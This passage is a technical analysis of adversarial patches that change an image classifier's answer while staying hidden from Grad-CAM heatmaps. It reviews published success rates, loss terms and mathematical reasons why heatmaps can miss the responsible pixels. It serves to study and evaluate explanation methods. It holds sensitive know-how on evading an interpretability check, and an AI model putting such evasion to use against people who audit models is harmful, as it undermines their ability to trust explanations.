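The cap is $M = -\log(0.001) \approx 6.9$. It is necessary because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Without it, lowering the original category's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million would raise its cross-entropy by another 6.9. This wouldn't help the attacker, because the classifier's answer would already be wrong, but it would improve the loss far more than the heatmap term could, which is at most λ = 0.001.

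With the cap, the first term is zero once the original category's probability falls below 0.001. The category can't then be the top prediction, because the highest of 1,000 probabilities is always at least 0.001. Only the heatmap term still changes the pixels, and its tiny weight no longer matters because each step uses only the gradient's sign. The targeted loss doesn't have quite the same problem, because its cross-entropy can't fall below zero. The released script drops the cross-entropy when the target is the top prediction, which has a similar effect to the cap.

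For a universal patch, the attacker adds up the targeted loss over $N$ training images:

$$\min_z \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[\ \ell_{ce}(\tilde{x}_n; t) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{ij} \hat{G}^t_{ij}(\tilde{x}_n)\, m_{ij}\ \Big]$$

Every $\tilde{x}_n$ contains the same patch. The optimiser processes the photos in small batches and updates the patch using the combined gradient of each batch. The mask stays fixed, unlike in the training method of Brown and colleagues, so training prepares the patch for new photos but not for new positions.

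The heatmap term makes a universal patch harder to train. A patch made for one bulldog photo can shift the heatmap's highlights to whatever else is in that photo. A universal patch has to shift them away from itself in photos with different objects in different places, and a change that lowers the heatmap values over the patch in one photo may raise them in another.

### Why the two goals can conflict

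In a network that averages its final feature maps, the target category's logit is, apart from a constant, proportional to the sum of the heatmap's cells before Grad-CAM sets the negative ones to zero. The two goals therefore conflict, because any positive evidence the patch creates in its own cells raises both the logit and the heatmap there. To satisfy both terms, the patch has to change the answer some other way. VGG19-BN has more layers between its heatmap and its logits, so the link is less direct, but strong evidence under the patch will usually still raise the heatmap there.

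λ sets how much confidence the attacker will give up for a colder patch. Suppose that the patch's share of the heatmap could fall from 75% to 5%. With λ = 0.05, the heatmap term would improve by 0.035. That is worth a fall in the target's probability from 100% to about 97%, but no further. With λ = 1.25, the improvement is 0.875, which would be worth a fall to about 42%. At that level another category could come out on top.

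The balance between the two goals also shifts during the attack. In the toy example, the target's probability is 90%, and λ has to exceed 0.8 to reverse the update to pixel 1. If the probability were 10%, with the same activations, the cross-entropy would be nine times as steep and λ would have to exceed 7.2. The optimiser will therefore mostly change the classifier's prediction first and reduce the patch's Grad-CAM heat later.

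Chou and colleagues found the two goals conflicted so much that they doubted the attack was practical. They first added noise to a working "toaster" patch to reduce the heatmap, which worked but made the patch fool the classifier less often. They then optimised both goals together, giving the misclassification term a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and the heatmap term $1 - w$, equivalent to λ = $(1-w)/w$. For each weight they made 40 patches and tried each one on 100 photos. They counted a patch as hidden if it overlapped the Grad-CAM region by less than half. Patches that did better at one goal did worse at the other, and even at the best weight only about 10% of attempts on average achieved both.

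An earlier team concluded that Grad-CAM captures something inherent in the patch, which an attacker can't minimise without weakening the attack. This was too pessimistic, since Subramanya and colleagues later did far better. One difference is that most of their patches had to work on only one photo, but they also succeeded with universal patches.

Another possible reason is the loss. Chou and colleagues describe minimising the Grad-CAM output but don't mention normalising it. If they penalised the raw heatmap, their optimiser had to reduce the positive evidence for "toaster" everywhere in the photo, which conflicts directly with making the classifier output "toaster". Penalising only the patch's share of the heatmap allows that evidence to remain, as long as it appears outside the patch.

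## How often does the joint attack succeed?

When Subramanya and colleagues made a separate hiding patch for each photo, the classifier output the target category for 78% to 95% of the photos, depending on the network. On average, the patch held 3% to 8% of the heat in the heatmap, compared with 38% to 76% for ordinary patches on the same networks. The researchers did not report how often both halves of the attack worked on the same photo, but their averages imply a rate of at least 64% in the main experiment, if a patch counts as hidden when it holds less than half of the heat.

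| Network | Attack | Photos | Target accuracy | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | Targeted | 50,000 from ImageNet | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| VGG19-BN | Non-targeted | Same 50,000 | No target (99.95% of labels changed) | 2.61% |
| VGG19-BN | Uniform heatmap | Number not stated | 83.5% | 14.99% |
| ResNet-34 | Targeted | 5,000 from ImageNet | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Targeted | 5,000 from ImageNet | 93.6% | 5.3% |
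| GAIN_ext | Targeted | 4,952 from PASCAL VOC | 94.70% | 3.2% |
| GAIN_ext | Universal, average of 20 categories | PASCAL VOC test photos | 93.63% | 0.9% |

Every patch measures 64×64 pixels, so 8.2% of a uniform heatmap's total would fall on the patch. All of the attacks are white-box and target convolutional networks from 2018 or earlier.

With 50,000 photos, random sampling could shift the 77.88% figure by only about 0.4 percentage points. The attack's settings probably affect it much more, but the table includes only one setting for each attack.

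### What happens to the other 22%

On VGG19-BN, ordinary patches reached the target category on 99.98% of the photos, so adding the heatmap term lowered the success rate by about 22 percentage points. Subramanya and colleagues attribute the drop to the task being harder.

Most of the failed attacks still changed the predicted label. Only 2.95% of the photos kept their original label, while 19.17% (9,585 photos) received a label that was neither the original nor the target. An attacker who would accept any wrong label therefore succeeded on 97% of the photos. But the loss only suppressed the heatmap for the target category, so a heatmap for a different wrong label might well highlight the patch.

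Part of the 22-point gap may arise because the two attacks stop optimising at different points. In the released script, the ordinary attack stops after about 257 rounds if the target category has been the top prediction for the last few rounds, so it usually ends with the target on top. The hiding attack normally runs for all 750 rounds and keeps the last patch, even if the target stopped being the top prediction at the final step. It is unknown how many failures an attacker could avoid by saving the best patch instead, and the script may differ from the code that produced the published figures.

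The attack can also change the label but fail to hide the patch completely in the heatmap. In their supplementary material, Subramanya and colleagues show a photo of a radiator grille that the network labels "stole", the attacker's target, but whose heatmap still shows some of the patch. This photo counts as a success in the target accuracy.

The non-targeted attack did better on both measures. The hiding patch left the original label in place on 0.05% of the photos, about 25 out of 50,000, and the ordinary patch on 0.06%. The heatmap term thus cost nothing measurable. ("Original label" here means the network's own answer on the clean photo, which was correct 74.24% of the time.)

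A likely reason is that the attacker can use whichever wrong category is easiest to hide. The supplementary material shows four photos attacked with both an ordinary patch and a hiding patch, and the two patches led to different wrong answers every time. For example, the classifier labeled a black grouse as a partridge with the ordinary patch and as a baseball with the hiding patch. It labeled a street sign as a lampshade with the ordinary patch and as a patio with the hiding patch. Four examples are too few to settle the matter, but they are consistent with the heatmap term influencing the choice of category.

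### Other networks and the uniform heatmap

For ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, Subramanya and colleagues moved the patch from the top-left corner to the top-right. Both networks predicted the attack's target class more often than VGG19-BN did. The patch was also better hidden on DenseNet-121, where a smaller share of the Grad-CAM heat fell on it.

This is a little surprising because both networks average their final feature maps, which might make the two goals conflict more than on VGG19-BN. The experiments can't show what caused the difference because the network and the corner changed together.

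On ResNet-34, the average energy ratio falls from 61.9% for the ordinary patch to 8.2%, the same as for a uniform heatmap. The patch is "hidden" in the sense that it no longer stands out on average, though the heatmap still has some energy there.

The uniform-heatmap variant hides the patch least well, leaving it with a 14.99% share, nearly twice the neutral level. Subramanya and colleagues show examples in which they consider the patch unidentifiable, such as a fiddler crab that the network labels "guillotine". However, these are selected images, and the patch's corner would still measure warmer than average. The variant reached the target more often than the standard hiding patch (83.5% against 77.88%). Its weaker hiding could explain this, but so could its additional rounds, larger steps or different λ.

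### A network trained on its own heatmaps

GAIN_ext should have been harder to attack, because its developers trained its Grad-CAM maps to fit the objects. If the attack worked on the other networks only because they lacked this training, it should have succeeded less often on GAIN_ext.

Hiding the patch from Grad-CAM didn't lower the attack's success rate. For each of the 4,952 test photos, Subramanya and colleagues made a patch targeting the category that the network considered least likely. The network chose that category for 94.70% of the photos with the hiding patches and 94.34% with the ordinary patches, a difference of about 18 photos. The hiding patches' share of the Grad-CAM heat was 92% lower than the ordinary patches' share. On VGG19-BN the reduction was 91%, so the first network's special training seems to have given no extra protection in relative terms.

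Target accuracy was higher for GAIN_ext than for VGG19-BN, but it would be wrong to attribute this to GAIN_ext's training. The difference could also arise because GAIN_ext chooses among 20 categories instead of 1,000, or because the optimiser took steps 20 times as large in the stated settings.

### Universal patches

The universal patches are the strictest test of whether the attack can change the classifier's prediction, because the attacker can't adjust them to the photo. Subramanya and colleagues trained one for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC categories. According to an early draft of the full paper, this training used 50 rounds per image.

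The heatmap half worked for every category. The highest average energy ratio was 3.7%, for "dining table", and six categories had 0.0% after rounding. Target accuracy varied much more:

| Target category | Ordinary patch: target accuracy | Hiding patch: target accuracy | Hiding patch: energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 92.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Car | 93.2% | 99.7% | 1.4% |
| TV monitor | 100% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
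| Sofa | 99.6% | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| Dining table | 99.0% | 87.3% | 3.7% |
| Boat | 98.8% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| Cow | 100% | 34.3% | 2.4% |

The hiding patch for "cow" succeeds far less often than any other. The other 19 categories average 96.8%, and the next lowest is "boat" at 84.5%. Subramanya and colleagues don't explain the failure. The ordinary "cow" patch held 94.4% of the heat, so the classifier may need very concentrated evidence to predict "cow". But the ordinary "TV monitor" patch held even more, and its hiding version worked on 99.0% of the photos. A single bad training run is just as plausible an explanation, since each category had only one hiding patch.

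The results for "bus" and "car" also suggest that chance affected the success rates. For both classes, the hiding patches reached the target about seven percentage points more often than the ordinary ones, even though they were trained for an extra goal. Differences of that size between two single patches don't mean much. The 66-point drop for "cow" is too large to dismiss, but it might be smaller with another training run.

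On average, the universal patches held 0.9% of the heat, compared with 3.2% for patches made separately for each photo on the same network. This doesn't show that universal patches are easier to hide, because the two attacks used different target categories and put different weights on hiding. The stated weight, λ, was 0.09 for the universal patches and 0.00001 for the others, which is 9,000 times as high. With equal weights, one would expect universal patches to hold more of the heat, since they have to stay hidden in photos they weren't optimised for.

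### How many photos meet both goals

The patch held 6.80% of the heat on average (the energy ratio), but it could be well hidden in most photos and obvious in a few. Those few might also be the very photos on which the classifier was fooled. To know how often the whole attack works, one would have to count the photos on which the classifier picks the target category and Grad-CAM also puts little heat on the patch.

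The averages do put a limit on how bad things could be. Call a patch hidden if it holds less than half of the heat. Energy ratios can't be negative, so Markov's inequality applies. It states that if the average of a non-negative quantity $E$ is $\bar{E}$, the share of cases in which $E$ is at least $a$ can't exceed $\bar{E}/a$. Here that gives

$$\Pr(E \ge 0.5) \;\le\; \frac{0.068}{0.5} = 0.136$$

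If more than 13.6% of the photos had at least half of their heat on the patch, the average share of heat on the patch would be above 6.80%, even if the other photos had none there.

So the patch is exposed in at most 13.6% of the photos. In the worst case for the attacker, the classifier was fooled on all of them. Subtracting them from the 77.88% target accuracy leaves 64.3% of photos that meet both goals. The joint rate can't be higher than the target accuracy, so it lies between 64.3% and 77.88%.

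This assumes that the 6.80% is an average over all 50,000 photos, including those on which the attack missed its target. The description of the experiment suggests this but doesn't say so explicitly. If the average covers only the successful attacks, at least 86.4% of those were hidden, or at least 67.3% of all photos, so the 64% figure holds under both readings.

Applying the same calculation to the other experiments gives these ranges:

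| Attack | Both goals met on at least | Both goals met on at most |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN, targeted | 64.3% | 77.9% |
| VGG19-BN, non-targeted | 94.7% | 99.95% |
| VGG19-BN, uniform heatmap | 53.5% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-34, targeted | 73.9% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121, targeted | 83.0% | 93.6% |
| GAIN_ext, targeted | 88.3% | 94.7% |
| GAIN_ext, universal | 91.8% | 93.6% |

The last row is an average, and for "cow" alone the range is 29.5% to 34.3%. Most of these numbers are far above the roughly 10% that Chou and colleagues got when they tried to meet both goals, although they used a different test for "hidden".

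The true rates are probably nearer the upper ends of the ranges. For the rate on VGG19-BN to be at the lower end, 13.6% of the photos would need to have exactly half of their heat on the patch and the rest would need to have none there, which would be unusual for real heatmaps.

Half of the heat is a generous limit, though. A patch with 40% of the heat on 8.2% of the image would be easy to spot. With a stricter limit, the guarantee for VGG19-BN weakens quickly:

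| The patch counts as hidden below | Guaranteed joint rate |
|---|---|
| 50% of the heat | 64.3% |
| 25% | 50.7% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 8.2% (the neutral share) | None |

The published averages in the last row would be the same if every successful patch had held 8.7% of the heat and every failed one had held none. In that case, no successful patch would have been below its neutral share. The example heatmaps make this very unlikely, but finding out how often a successful patch has less heat than its surroundings would require rerunning the attack and recording both results for each photo.

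### Why the earlier paper has lower energy ratios

The 2018 workshop paper by Subramanya and colleagues gives lower energy ratios for the hiding patches on VGG19-BN as well, with 5.21% instead of 6.80% for the targeted attack and 2.00% instead of 2.61% for the non-targeted one, although the accuracies are the same. The early draft of the full paper also has lower ratios for GAIN_ext.

Dividing the new figures by the old ones shows a pattern:

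| Measurement | Earlier figure | 2019 figure | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN, hiding, targeted | 5.21% | 6.80% | 1.305 |
| VGG19-BN, hiding, non-targeted | 2.00% | 2.61% | 1.305 |
| VGG19-BN, ordinary, targeted | 58.39% | 76.26% | 1.306 |
| VGG19-BN, ordinary, non-targeted | 38.95% | 50.87% | 1.306 |
| GAIN_ext, hiding, targeted | 2.45% | 3.2% | 1.306 |
| GAIN_ext, ordinary, targeted | 29.02% | 37.90% | 1.306 |

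Allowing for rounding, every figure rose by the same factor, 64/49. The energy ratios for a second explanation method, which doesn't use Grad-CAM, also rose by that factor.

The researchers probably kept the same patches and heatmaps and changed a constant in the formula for the energy ratio, since new patches or a new way of drawing the heatmaps would have changed some averages more than others. The factor 64/49 equals the area of a 256×256 image divided by that of a 224×224 image. Both sizes are common in preparing ImageNet photos, so an early version of the formula may have used the wrong one. That would explain the numbers exactly, but it is unconfirmed.

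The ratio between hiding and ordinary patches is the same in both versions because a common factor cancels out. On VGG19-BN, the ordinary patch has 11.2 times as much of the heat as the hiding patch. Comparisons with the neutral 8.2% depend on the version, as does the Markov bound, which would rise from 64.3% to 67.5% with the older figure. The 2019 numbers are the better choice because they are more recent and make the attack look less successful.

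The universal patches don't follow this pattern. The early draft has only one target category, "potted plant", for which the ordinary patch held 61.91% of the heat. In the 2019 paper, the ordinary patch for the same category on the same network held 1.1%. The hiding patch's target accuracy also changed, from 92.28% to 99.2%, so the researchers evidently trained new patches. If the two experiments were otherwise alike, an ordinary "potted plant" patch can hold most of the heat or very little, depending on the training run. Some categories' ordinary patches may therefore hold little heat partly by chance, and not only because of how the network recognises those categories.

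### Smaller patches and newer networks

The hiding patches described so far all cover 8.2% of the image. In *Robust Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Deep Classification Models Based on Adversarial Images*, Le, Kang and Kim (2021) used smaller patches that cover 3% and 1.5% of the image (squares about 39 and 27 pixels wide in a 224×224 photo). They placed the patches away from the main objects and attacked four pre-trained networks on ImageNet photos.

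According to their abstract, the patches changed both the prediction and Grad-CAM's explanation of it, and some were less visible than others. The abstract describes checking the explanations by looking at masks and heatmaps, and gives no success rates or energy ratios. This is evidence that smaller joint attacks are possible, but it can't be compared with the figures above.

Patch size could greatly affect how often the joint attack succeeds. Dutta and Zhang's near-invisible patches had a 99.4% success rate on Swin Transformer Base when they covered 14% of the image, but only 72.2% when they covered 2%. Those patches had to be inconspicuous to people, but not hidden in the Grad-CAM explanation. A patch that has to both fool the classifier and stay hidden in the explanation also has a limited number of pixels to work with, so it may likewise succeed less often as it shrinks.

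The same experiments come closest to testing the joint attack on newer networks, but they test only whether the patch changes the prediction, because Dutta and Zhang's loss has no heatmap term. For comparison, they also ran Brown and colleagues' ordinary patch attack, with patches covering 14% of the image. This attack produced the target class on 99.8% of the photos with Swin Transformer Tiny and 97.9% with Swin Transformer Base. Patches can therefore change a transformer's prediction too, although these covered more of the image than the patches on VGG19-BN.

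Nobody seems to have published results for a patch trained with the joint objective against a transformer or a recent convolutional network. Results on those networks may fall above or below the 78% to 95% range. Target accuracy differed by nearly 16 percentage points even between VGG19-BN and DenseNet-121, which are both convolutional networks and were attacked on photos from the same collection.

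## How can the heatmap miss the patch that caused the answer?

Three features of Grad-CAM let a hiding patch change the answer and still get almost none of the heat. First, Grad-CAM uses one average weight per channel, even if the network treats that channel differently in different parts of the image. Second, the software draws each heatmap cell's value over the pixels beneath it, although other pixels also affect that value. Third, Grad-CAM discards negative values and normalises the map, so the patch looks colder whenever the rest of the map gets hotter.

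Subramanya and colleagues showed that a patch can be hidden from the heatmap but did not investigate why. The role of each mechanism in their attack is therefore inferred from the structure of the networks and from experiments that did not use such patches.

| Mechanism | Proof | Measurements elsewhere | Inference for hiding patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | Arithmetic, and a theorem about random networks | Trained networks put heat on regions that cannot affect the answer | Probably helps on VGG19-BN, but not on ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121 |
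| Receptive fields | A cell can respond to pixels far outside the area beneath it | In a few test images, cells depend on distant pixels | Probably the main route on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 |
| Clipping and normalisation | Follows from the formulas | None that isolates the effect | Could help on any of the networks |

### One weight for a whole channel

VGG19's first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position in a channel, so the same feature can count towards "soccer ball" in one corner of the image and against it in another. Grad-CAM replaces these effects with their average.

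The heatmap can miss the patch in a made-up network with two positions, $p$ under the patch and $q$ elsewhere. The last convolutional layer has two channels, and a single linear layer turns their activations into the target category's logit.

| | Weight at p | Weight at q | Activation at p | Activation at q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | +4 | −6 | 3 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 1 |

The logit is 4 × 3 − 6 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 14. The patch's position contributes 12 of the 14.

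In a linear layer, the gradient for each activation is simply its weight, so Grad-CAM averages the weights in each row:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{4 - 6}{2} = -1 \qquad\qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{0 + 2}{2} = 1$$

The heatmap values are then

$$G_p = \max(0,\; -1 \times 3 + 1 \times 0) = 0 \qquad\qquad G_q = \max(0,\; -1 \times 0 + 1 \times 1) = 1$$

All of the heat is at $q$. The patch's position supplied 86% of the logit and gets nothing.

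The weight of −6 is responsible for this, even though it multiplies an activation of zero and so has no effect on the logit. If we change only that weight, the logit stays at 14 but the heatmap changes completely:

| Weight of channel 1 at q | Average weight | Heat at p | Heat at q | Patch's share of the heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 92% |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
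| −6 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a simple repair. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives 4 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 12 at $p$ and −6 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 at $q$, which are the exact contributions of the two positions to the logit.

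A hiding patch could exploit channels like channel 1. Strengthening that channel under the patch raises the target category's logit, because the channel's local weight is positive, and lowers the patch's heat, because the channel's average weight is negative. This improves both terms of the joint objective until the heat reaches zero. VGG19-BN has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, so the optimiser has many chances to find one like this, but nobody seems to have counted how many such channels there are or measured how much hiding patches use them.

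VGG19-BN's last max-pooling layer adds to the mismatch. It passes on only the largest activation in each 2×2 block, so at least three-quarters of the cells in every channel have a gradient of zero, meaning that a slight change to any one of them would not affect the logit. Grad-CAM still multiplies these activations by the same average weight as the ones the layer passes on.

### How far HiResCAM's guarantee goes

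Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM splits the logit correctly, apart from a constant, when the network has one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. VGG19 has three, with ReLUs between them, so the proof doesn't apply.

The heatmap can miss the patch when the logit saturates. Suppose that later layers compute $y = 10 - \max(0,\, 10 - A_p)$ and that the patch produces $A_p = 12$. The logit is 10, and it would fall to 0 if $A_p$ fell to 0. But a small change in $A_p$ around 12 does not change the logit, so the gradient is zero. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM would therefore both assign the patch zero importance, even though the logit depends on it entirely.

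To measure Grad-CAM's error where the guarantee holds, Draelos and Carin modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 so that each ended in one fully connected layer without averaging its feature maps first. They compared Grad-CAM's maps with the networks' actual calculations on the PASCAL VOC validation photos. The average distance between the two (the square root of the summed squared differences) ranged from 0.63 for "sofa" to 3.03 for "airplane", both on the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every category because its formula is the calculation they used as the correct answer.

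These distances show that the maps differ, but they make it hard to tell how badly Grad-CAM would mislead someone. Draelos and Carin's chest CT examples are easier to judge. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM on the same network and scan highlighted the heart and the body wall. Averaging can therefore move the heat to the wrong organ even without an attacker.

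### Heat on pixels that cannot affect the answer

If averaging can take credit away from the region that produced the answer, it should also be able to credit a region that had no effect. Two groups tested this by building networks in which they knew part of the image was irrelevant.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photos in a 2×2 grid and gave each its own classification head, so that no photo could influence another's score. The top-left and bottom-right photos belonged to the same category. Grad-CAM's heatmap for the top-left score highlighted both of them, on VGG19 and on ResNet-152. Grad-CAM averages gradients to get its weights, and only the top-left photo had nonzero gradients. But it applied those weights to the whole grid, so it also picked up similar features in the bottom-right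 photo. Layer-CAM, a related method that doesn't average the gradients, avoided the error.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead disconnected part of a single image from the classifier's output. They removed the last max-pooling layer from VGG16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG19, so that 14×14 feature maps fed directly into the fully connected layers. They then fixed the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of the maps at zero. The top five rows still respond to some pixels below them, because their receptive fields extend downwards. By tracing these connections back to the image, the researchers found that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the area, could not affect the output.

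The network still worked reasonably well. After training on ImageNet, its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of validation photos, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the disconnection.

The researchers then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same category, one above the other. They built one set by joining the top of one ImageNet photo to the bottom of another, and generated the other set with DALL·E 3. The lower animal was wholly or mostly in the disconnected zone. For the enlarged heatmap $\Lambda$, they measured

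$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{disconnected}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. The correct result is zero. Multiplied by 100, the scores were:

| Method | Joined photos | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Six other methods | 19.9 to 51.7 | 18.5 to 55.8 |

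Unlike the energy ratio, the score of 22.7 is not a share of the heat. A uniform heatmap would score about 49, because the disconnected zone covers 24% of the area and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49. If the heat were spread evenly within each zone, a score of 22.7 would mean that about 12% of it was in the disconnected zone. Grad-CAM therefore gave this zone less heat than its share by area, but it should have given it none.

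Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that a simpler network has this problem before any training. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a max-pooling layer and one linear layer. The weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, and all the others are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected heat in each cell satisfies

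$$\mathbb{E}[G_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert \mathbf{m}_{ij}\rVert_2$$

Here $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and $\mathbf{m}_{ij}$ is the block of pixels that feeds the cell. The right-hand side is positive for every block that isn't completely black, including the blocks in the disconnected half.

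In the proof, all the gradients in the lower half are zero, but each channel weight is the average gradient over the whole map, so the upper half makes the weights non-zero. Grad-CAM multiplies these weights by the activations in the lower half and adds up the results. The total is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its mean is zero. Grad-CAM then sets negative totals to zero, which raises the mean above zero.

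The condition $V > 20$ comes from a rough inequality in the proof. With fewer filters, the expected heat is still positive, but the bound is too weak to prove it. More seriously, the theorem describes an average over random networks, so it doesn't establish what a particular trained network will do. The experiment with the VGG-like network partly addresses this limitation.

In both experiments, Grad-CAM highlighted pixels that had no effect on the answer. With a hiding patch, it misses pixels that had a large effect. The two errors are connected because, after normalisation, heat in an irrelevant region lowers the share of the region that produced the answer.

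### Patches that act through other cells

HiResCAM put no heat in the disconnected zone, but it had a different flaw on the same network. It gives zero to all nine disconnected rows of cells, which cover 61% of the image once the software enlarges the map, although only 24% of the image is actually disconnected. Pixels in the other 37% under those rows can affect the answer through the top five rows of cells, so a patch there could change the prediction, but HiResCAM could never highlight it.

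This error comes from receptive fields, and changing the weights doesn't remove it. It matters most for networks such as ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. In these networks, averaging the gradients loses no information, and the map before clipping divides the logit exactly among positions, apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical in this case.

Patches designed to hide from the heatmap still worked well on both networks, with more than 90% of the heat outside the patch on average. If the heatmaps came from the final feature maps, most of the positive evidence for the target category was in cells outside the patch. The clean photo may have supplied some of that evidence, but it would rarely have contained enough, because the attacker chose the target at random.

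The patch can create this evidence because other cells also respond to its pixels. Take two pixels inside the patch, $u$ and $v$, with values between 0 and 1. Cell $P$ is above the patch and cell $Q$ is next to it:

$$P = \max(0,\; 4u - 2v) \qquad\qquad Q = \max(0,\; 0.5u + v)$$

Let the target category's logit be $P + Q$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the two activations, and let its only rival have a fixed logit of 1. The heatmap then equals the two activations.

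| | u | v | P | Q | Target's logit | Target's probability | Heat on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% | no heat |
| Ordinary patch | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 97% | 89% |
| Hiding patch | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 56% | 0% |

The hiding patch changes the answer entirely through $Q$. The heatmap correctly locates the evidence in the last layer, but the pixels that produced that evidence are under $P$. Hiding also weakens the attack, because the attacker gives up the strongest way to influence the logit and succeeds by a much smaller margin. This may partly explain why hiding patches reached the target less often than ordinary ones on ResNet-34.

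Other researchers had described this weakness without patches. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that, in the worst case, a class activation map may give no credit to the pixel responsible for a prediction. It also casts doubt on whether cells in vision transformers correspond to the pixels at the same location, so the problem may not be limited to convolutional networks.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested how far the influence reaches in trained networks. For each cell in a 7×7 feature map, they gradually changed the image to push that cell's activations towards zero and looked at which pixels had changed most. On a photo of a bear, some cells in ResNet-101 depended mainly on a small part, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In two deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the centre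 of the face. In a shallower network, they depended mostly on the pixels beneath them.

This is useful evidence for the attack because the researchers also used gradients to optimise the pixels. But they show the pattern on one photo per task and don't report what share of a cell's response comes from outside its area. They also let every pixel change, whereas a patch attacker controls only a small square.

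Influence usually fades with distance, so the cells bordering the patch are probably the easiest for the patch to use. This would fit the weak effect on the opposite corner in the uniform-heatmap experiment. Checking it would require the heat in each cell around the patch, which Subramanya and colleagues don't report.

The usual way of enlarging the heatmap hides the overlap between receptive fields, because interpolation colours each pixel using only the nearest cells. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) instead proposes spreading each cell's value over the image as a Gaussian, to match the area that influences that cell. This could put some of the heat from neighbouring cells back on the patch, but it would also spread heat over irrelevant pixels on the other side of those cells.

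### Negative values and rival categories

Clipping makes a cell that counts against a category look the same as a cell that has no effect. In the example with averaged weights, the patch's total before clipping was −3 and the other position's was +1. Clipping makes the patch's cell cold, whereas a map that kept the negative value would at least show that something unusual was happening there.

In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) criticise class activation mapping for setting negative values to zero. The output can still depend on a position with a negative value, so showing it as zero is misleading. They also point out that the cut-off at zero is arbitrary. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every category's map leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the heatmap a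 great deal.

For example, suppose the target category's values are −1 at the patch and 3 elsewhere. After clipping, the patch has 0% of the heat. If we add 2 to every category's values, the target's become 1 and 5, and the patch has 17%. Adding 10 instead gives 9 and 13, and the patch has 41%. All three versions of the network would give identical answers to every photo.

Normalisation can hide a patch even if its own cells stay hot. Suppose these cells hold 6 units of heat and the rest of the map holds 2, so the patch's share is 75%. If the patch also raises the rest of the map to 54 units, its share falls to 10%, although its own cells contribute as much as before. On ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, where the channel weights are fixed, the patch can raise the heat of other cells only if it lies within their receptive fields.

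There is also a way to change the answer without adding any evidence for the target category. The classifier picks the highest logit, so the patch can lower the logits of the target's rivals. Here is a made-up case with two categories, in which each logit is the sum of two cells:

| | "Soccer ball" at patch | "Soccer ball" elsewhere | "Bulldog" at patch | "Bulldog" elsewhere | Logits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
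| Without the patch | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 and 5 | Bulldog |
| With the patch | 0 | 2 | −4 | 4 | 2 and 0 | Soccer ball |

The patch changes only one number, from 1 to −4, which reverses the answer. The "soccer ball" heatmap is the same as before, with all its heat away from the patch. The "bulldog" heatmap doesn't reveal the patch either, because Grad-CAM clips the −4 to zero. The attack would work even if no cell responded to pixels outside its own area.

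Lowering the logits of rival categories reduces the cross-entropy loss, as does raising the target's logit, so real hiding patches may work partly by lowering rivals. That is unlikely to be enough by itself on ImageNet, where a randomly chosen target may start behind hundreds of other categories, and the patch would have to push all of them down. The logits before and after the attack would show how much this contributes, but Subramanya and colleagues don't report them.

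## Does a hidden patch prove that Grad-CAM is wrong?

A hidden patch proves that Grad-CAM can miss the region that caused an error. But hiding the patch probably also makes the wrong answer depend more on the rest of the photo, in which case a heatmap that highlights those other areas is partly right. The attack also doesn't show how often Grad-CAM fails on ordinary photos.

### The argument step by step

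Subramanya and colleagues use their attack to test Grad-CAM. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker changed only the pixels inside the patch.
2. The cause of the wrong answer must therefore be inside the patch.
3. A reliable explanation of the wrong answer must highlight its cause.
4. Grad-CAM's heatmap for the wrong answer doesn't highlight the patch.
5. Grad-CAM is therefore unreliable here.

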